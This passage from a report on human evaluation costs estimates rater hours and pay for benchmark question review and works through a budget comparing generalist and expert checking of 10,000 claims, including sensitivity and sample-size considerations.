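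According to Phan and colleagues, about 13,000 questions passed the filter. One to three reviews of each, at three to five minutes per review, would take between 650 and 3,250 hours in total. A full hour on each of the 2,500 final questions would take 2,500 hours. Anyone building a similar benchmark could therefore screen all the submissions with one quick review and save the thorough check for the questions about to enter the benchmark, though an hour may still be too short for some of them.

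### What rating time costs

The generalist in the first section charges $1 for three minutes, or $20 an hour. This is close to the $16 to $21 an hour that US raters for Google reportedly earned in 2025, and to the $15 to $20 that Metropolitansky and Larson paid their freelancers. An outsourcing firm may charge much more. Niwa and colleagues paid one roughly $50 an hour, so a project should base its budget on a quotation rather than on raters' reported earnings.

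The expert's $15 for six minutes assumes a rate of $150 an hour. Actual fees depend heavily on the profession, the country and the task. The Rwandan clinicians in Williams and colleagues' study, for example, received about $9.17 per answer. The rates that the contracting firm Mercor advertises may describe its best-paid projects, and they leave out whatever Mercor adds to the client's bill.

It is hard to tell whether there are enough experts. Mercor had 30,000 contractors in 2025, which shows that a company can recruit many people quickly, but not that it can find an employment lawyer for a particular state at short notice. Suitable credentials don't guarantee good work either, as FinanceBench found with a quarter of its annotators.

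HLE-Verified offers more direct evidence of a shortage of experts. A large technology company organised the review, which still left 689 questions, more than a quarter of the benchmark, uncertain. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of these with the kind of specialist who could help resolve it. Missing expertise was only one reason for the uncertainty. Some questions depended on unstated assumptions or on points that experts dispute, and more experts would not necessarily settle those.

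### A budget for 10,000 claims

Suppose a project has 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them high-stakes, and that 20% of the high-stakes claims and 20% of the rest are false. By the first section's figures, a generalist catches 60% of false claims and an expert 90%. Each claim gets one check.

| Plan | Cost | Hours | False claims missed | High-stakes false claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists check everything | $10,000 | 500 | 800 | 80 |
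| Experts check everything | $150,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Experts check only high-stakes claims | $24,000 | 550 | 740 | 20 |

Under the last plan, generalists check 9,000 claims for $9,000 and miss 720 of the 1,800 false ones. Experts check the other 1,000 for $15,000 and miss 20 of the 200 false ones.

Compared with using generalists alone, this plan costs $14,000 more and cuts the number of high-stakes errors missed from 80 to 20. Having experts check everything would give the same result, but this plan does it for less than a sixth of the price. The overall detection rate rises only from 60% to 63%, so a manager who saw just that figure might decide that the experts weren't worth the extra money.

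In this example, experts are no more efficient at finding errors among high-stakes claims than among other claims. Each additional error they catch costs about $233 under either plan that uses them ($14,000 / 60 or $140,000 / 600). The case for the cheaper plan therefore depends entirely on high-stakes errors doing more harm. If a missed error does $1,000 of harm in the high-stakes group and $50 elsewhere, paying $233 to catch one is worthwhile only in the high-stakes group.

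The budget also excludes the cost of sorting the claims. At ten seconds each, sorting 10,000 claims would add about 28 hours and $560 at the generalist's rate, which is cheap if the sorting is accurate.

The experts' 90% detection rate is probably the most doubtful assumption, because high-stakes claims may be harder than average or the experts may have to work too fast. If experts catch only 70% of false claims and everything else stays the same, the plan that reserves them for high-stakes claims costs the same but misses 60 high-stakes errors instead of 20. That is a quarter fewer than the 80 that generalists miss, instead of three quarters fewer. Each additional error caught then costs $700, and the overall detection rate falls from 63% to 61%.

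Most of the plan's benefit is gone, but the overall rate has moved by only two percentage points. A project that changes its time limits, pay or staffing should therefore report detection rates separately for high-stakes claims and other claims.

The high-stakes group also needs a large enough sample of its own. A random sample of 500 claims from this batch would contain about 50 high-stakes claims, of which about 10 would be false. If raters caught 6 of those 10, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, too wide to tell a rate of 60% from one of 80%. Reducing the margin to about 10 points would take roughly 90 false high-stakes claims, which means checking about 450 of the 1,000 high-stakes claims in the batch.
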